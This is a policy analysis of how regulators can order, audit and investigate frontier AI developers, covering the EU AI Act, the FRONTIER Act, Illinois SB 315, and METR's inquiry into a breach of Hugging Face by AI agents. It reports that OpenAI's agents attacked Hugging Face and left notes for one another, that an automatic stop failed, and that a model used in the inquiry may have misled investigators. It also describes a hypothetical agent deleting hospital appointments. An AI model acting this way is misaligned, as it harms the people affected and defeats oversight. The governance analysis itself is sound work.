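### Powers to order a response

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both definitions refer to AI systems rather than models. If applied to a model on the developer's servers, withdrawal would stop new customers from getting access, and recall would cut off existing ones.

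The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any safety commitments the developer offers binding. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach this condition to withdrawal or recall, which must only be necessary and appropriate. A developer would probably argue in court that withdrawal or recall needs at least as much evidence as the milder risk-reduction measures. The article also sets no timetable for an emergency.

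Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

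The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 order would have been difficult to justify under it, because a handful of vulnerabilities that older models could also find would not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. But the government could still argue that export controls protect national security more generally, and a court would have to decide whether the bill prevented the government from using them this way.

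An order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The developer must be technically able to stop the model, and someone must have the authority to order it to. The name of Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, another bill in the House, describes only the first requirement. California's failed SB 1047 also concentrated on technical ability, while the FRONTIER Act would supply the authority. Stopping a model may involve more than one company, because some cloud companies run it on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of every partner that holds the weights. The September incident at OpenAI, in which the automatic stop did not work, is a reason to test the switch as well.

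### A fast incident across borders

Suppose that late on a Saturday a customer in Brazil gives an agent a routine task. The agent runs on an American company's model, which the customer rents through a cloud service. The agent breaks into booking software used by hospitals in Germany and Australia and starts deleting appointments. By Sunday morning it has affected 40 hospitals, and nobody knows whether other customers' agents will do the same.

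The cloud company or the developer could close the account within minutes, but the hospitals would first have to find out which company to call. In July Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were attacking it, but not whose agents they were. A phone line staffed day and night at each large developer would probably save more time here than a new legal power.

If other agents start behaving the same way, someone has to decide whether to restrict the model for everyone. German officials could take the matter to the Commission's AI Office. But withdrawing the model from the European market would not stop an agent rented from Brazil, and it would cut off European hospitals that use the model safely. The Commission would need the developer to add a safeguard that worked worldwide. If the developer refused, the Commission would have to complete an evaluation before it could require the safeguard,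 and it is unlikely to finish one in a weekend.

The Commerce Department has more direct power over an American developer. Under the FRONTIER Act it could suspend the model everywhere, but the Secretary would need evidence that the deleted appointments threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That evidence would be in German and Australian hospitals, and the evidence about the model would be on the developer's servers. The bill requires the organisations that assess the very largest developers to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, which in this case could mean by Tuesday night. Smaller frontier developers are not covered by this requirement. Australia would have no comparable power over the developer and would have to ask the Americans for help.

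Deployers also need to hear about the problem before their software stops working. The developer and the cloud company can each write to their own customers, but neither may know which hospitals use a product that another firm built on the model. The warning has to pass from firm to firm, and one firm with nobody on duty can delay it. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, the provider of a faulty high-risk system must inform its deployers when it corrects or withdraws the system. Article 93 contains no similar duty for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could require developers and resellers to keep emergency contacts and forward warnings within a few hours.

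Restarting the model raises the same problem of who decides. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a participant's illness interrupted one of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trials in 2020, the company needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue. An AI developer has no equivalent list of regulators to satisfy. If the American order ended while Germany still considered the model unsafe, the developer could keep it off the European market, but agents running elsewhere could still reach German hospitals.

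Governments have only begun to arrange this kind of cooperation. In September President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon, although Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". For an American model, the practical arrangement would be for the US government to decide quickly whether to stop it, using evidence from any affected country, and to explain any refusal to do so. Other governments would then depend on American judgement about risks to their own citizens. They have reason to hesitate, because the Fable 5 order, a single American decision made on a Friday evening, took the model away from users everywhere.

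## Checking developers: audits, investigations and penalties

Most duties on frontier developers depend on what the developer says about itself. The company writes its own safety framework, tests its own model, decides whether the results are acceptable and reports its own incidents. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this complaint about the AI Act in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests.

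The laws already forbid some false statements. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bar a developer from knowingly giving a false impression in a transparency report. But a ban on lying has little effect if nobody outside the company can detect a lie, and it doesn't help when a developer is honestly mistaken about its model.

### What the Illinois audits will test

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year.

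The auditor will check whether the developer followed the required procedures. METR points out that the statute does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to delay release if experts judge more than 20 of the answers dangerous. The auditor can confirm that staff asked all 200 questions, that the experts counted 14 dangerous answers, and that the right person approved the release, but the audit does not cover whether a limit of 20 is too high.

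A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass an audit easily, while one that promises more has more ways to fail, which could encourage companies to promise less. Still, checking whether developers follow their procedures can reveal serious problems. For example, if OpenAI's published framework had included its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, an auditor could have reported how long staff took to stop the training run in September.

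Under SB 315, the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and not copy them. The audit report must explain any important departures from the required procedures, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report online. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy and may ask for access to the full report.

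### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers. For very large developers, probably about five companies, it would add a more demanding check by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer had followed its safeguards and whether those safeguards were adequate. Its work would also cover internal use.

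Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot tone down the findings before officials see them. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has seven days after that to give its opinion of the plan. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

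IVOs would apply an odd standard. They would accept a model's safeguards if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. A model with larger benefits could pass with an even greater risk, although the people who benefit may not be the ones a disaster would harm. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prevent this through the minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to do so.

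The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the IVO system because it would use the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria. Few officials know how to test a frontier model, and the government would struggle to match the salaries of people who do.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without this protection, a single disaster could bankrupt any firm that had approved the model, and few would take the work. But it would also let a careless IVO avoid paying damages. Its main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary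 would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

This threat is credible only if the licensing office works. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up that office. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in its list of definitions, lets the Secretary of Commerce choose who fills it, and appropriates no money for the work. Registration fees would cover only the cost of running the register. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the office had licensed one that could take on a client, so a slow or unfunded office could delay the whole system indefinitely.

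### When the audited company pays

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, developers choose and pay their auditors. Both texts bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and developers from making payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but auditors will still want the developer to hire them again.

Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years. After the first audit, it has $27 million in future fees to lose. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, issuing one costs the auditor $5.4 million on average, almost twice its fee for the audit. The pressure would be worse for IVOs, because a firm with only five possible clients cannot easily replace one.

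There is good evidence from another field that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

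Frontier AI would be harder to audit this way because two honest teams may disagree about what a model can do, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke from a chimney. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors, but a central fund would work even with three auditing firms. Developers could pay a fee to the state, which would choose the auditor and decide whether to keep using that firm. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its registration scheme, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

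Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. These measures would have helped developers and officials avoid dishonest auditors, but auditors would still have depended financially on the companies they audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have had to watch the certifiers closely.

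The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether IVOs were really independent of the AI industry and whether there were enough of them. That would alert Congress to any problems, but it would be simpler to stop developers from choosing their own IVOs from the start.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who test the model itself can complement audits of procedure. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to engage independent evaluators for each new model with systemic risk, and at least every six months for their most capable models. According to METR, the evaluators should have enough access, information, time and computing power to do the work properly. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release.

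Adequate access may include the model's written reasoning, a version with few safeguards, and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a request). A tester with only the public version may learn that the model refuses a dangerous request but not whether the model could carry it out. The Code requires this access only where it is appropriate for assessing the risk and compatible with keeping the model secure. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, although outside evaluation is partly meant to establish whether that is true.

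In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI made a similar pledge. An embedded evaluator could see problems that a four-week test of a finished model would miss. For example, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who worked there every day and had no stake in the release schedule might have pressed staff to investigate.

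The value of these pledges depends on their terms. An evaluator is closer to a consultant than an inspector if they need the company's permission to publish or if the company can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses, but it took place before the pledge.

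Later in September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company can decline to hire an auditor without breaking the law. It is unclear whether the signatories have hired any under the accord. The accord could be useful if it gets companies used to outside scrutiny before a law requires it, but it could equally give Congress an excuse not to pass such a law.

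### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face breach, and their inquiry shows what voluntary access can achieve. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved and why. OpenAI requested the one about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, and it also set the dates under investigation.

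The agreement excluded several things the public would want to know. Wijk and colleagues say it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI cooperated within those limits. The investigators initially had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a set of 1,196 transcripts. To check that set, they chose 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They revised their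 report substantially after each return visit, so their account would have been worse under the original terms.

They still could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask its staff for data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a competitor's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process its confidential records.

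OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators published. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators noted this redaction in the report.

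The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. But METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that takes no fee is therefore still not fully independent if the company can deny it access next time.

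A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the reader undervalues the investigation. Without it, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for almost everything it knows about the agents' reasoning. The reader also proposed that the law should require companies to submit to investigation once an incident is severe enough.

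METR wants broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish the basic facts. The July agreement was roughly for an inquiry of this shorter kind.

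### An investigation board for AI

The usual model for compulsory investigation is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Congress established it and gave it the power to subpoena evidence, so it can legally require a company to hand over records, but it cannot fine anyone. Aircraft makers and airlines supply experts to its investigations because they know their machines best, but the board writes the conclusions. It is separate from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

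The Cyber Safety Review Board copied part of this design in 2022. It could investigate major computer break-ins, but it was created by executive order and had no subpoena power. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft's email service strongly criticized the company's security, which shows that a board can do good work without subpoena power when a company cooperates. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

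| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Power to demand evidence | Yes, by subpoena | No | No |
| Who could end its work | Congress, by changing the law | The administration | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |
| Control over publication | The board writes its own conclusions | The board wrote its own report | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

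Subpoena power would matter even more for AI than for aviation, because a crashed plane leaves wreckage, while most of the evidence about an AI agent is in its developer's logs. Investigators would also need the power to order a developer to preserve those logs and the model. An AI board would at first lack aviation's decades of experience in working out why machines fail.

The FRONTIER Act would not create such a board. Its closest equivalent is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment after an incident. This power would apply only to the very largest developers, and the assessment could be done by the same IVO that had approved the developer's safeguards before they failed. That IVO would have an obvious reason to blame something other than those safeguards. The bill could avoid this by requiring a different organisation to investigate any serious incident.

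### The AI Office's powers

Europe has no investigation board for AI either, but the European Commission has considerable powers of its own. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The process can escalate in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and other information. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.
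2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can demand access for this purpose and appoint independent experts to help. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

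The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before imposing a fine. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a developer can face the maximum fine for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. Without this penalty, a company with something to hide might prefer to stay silent. Before fining a developer, the Commission must tell it the preliminary findings and hear its response.

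Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the rules. They may notice missing documentation or an unexplained change in the model long before an official does. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate reporting channel for these businesses.

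### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. 24 August seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Many developers therefore appear to have missed even a fairly simple duty, which officials could check by looking at a company's website.

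In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, and in November it asked for more detail. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet begun a formal evaluation over these incidents or decided on a fine.

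The Commission took four months from gaining its powers to considering formal proceedings, which is fairly quick for a regulator but slow compared with the technology. OpenAI paused and restarted its most advanced training within that time. The Commission must also first settle a difficult legal question, because developers can argue that the Act exempts models still in testing. If it opened a case and lost on that point, other developers would have less reason to cooperate. The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for the Commission to use every step available to it, up to fines and removal from the market.

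### How large the penalties are

American penalties are much smaller, at least for a single violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
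| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, but higher for repeat violations | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois sets higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The equivalent penalty in the federal bill is $10,000 a day, and violating an emergency order issued under the bill could cost up to $10 million a day.

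For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so it will always set the maximum for the largest developers.

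The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter than it first appears because its penalties accrue daily. If a developer filed an incident report 26 days late, as late as OpenAI's warning to Australia would have been under a 72-hour rule, the bill would allow a fine of up to $26 million. In California, the same delay would cost at most $1 million if a court treated it as one violation. Even $26 million is less than half a day's revenue for the company in the example, but a fine that grows each day gives the developer a reason to report sooner.

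The FRONTIER Act would also let states enforce its reporting rules if the federal government did not. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue for a penalty or a court order. If the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. This is a useful safeguard against a federal administration that prefers not to act, though states would enforce federal rules rather than their own.

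### Staff and access to models

To impose any of these penalties, officials need enough expertise to recognise a violation. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators, who would also have to promote the use of AI in Europe. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but many of the best qualified have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

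Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to rely on developers to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether it had formally asked for access to Mythos. He also gave no details of how the Commission would protect a model that could help an attacker who gained access to it.

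The Commission can now demand access and fine a developer that refuses. But officials still need to know what to ask for, have somewhere secure to run the tests, and be able to tell whether they have received the right version of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot fine anyone, yet it tested Mythos directly when the Commission could not, because it had experienced testers and Anthropic was willing to work with them. If a developer is less willing, the Commission will need testers as good as the institute's to use its legal powers well.
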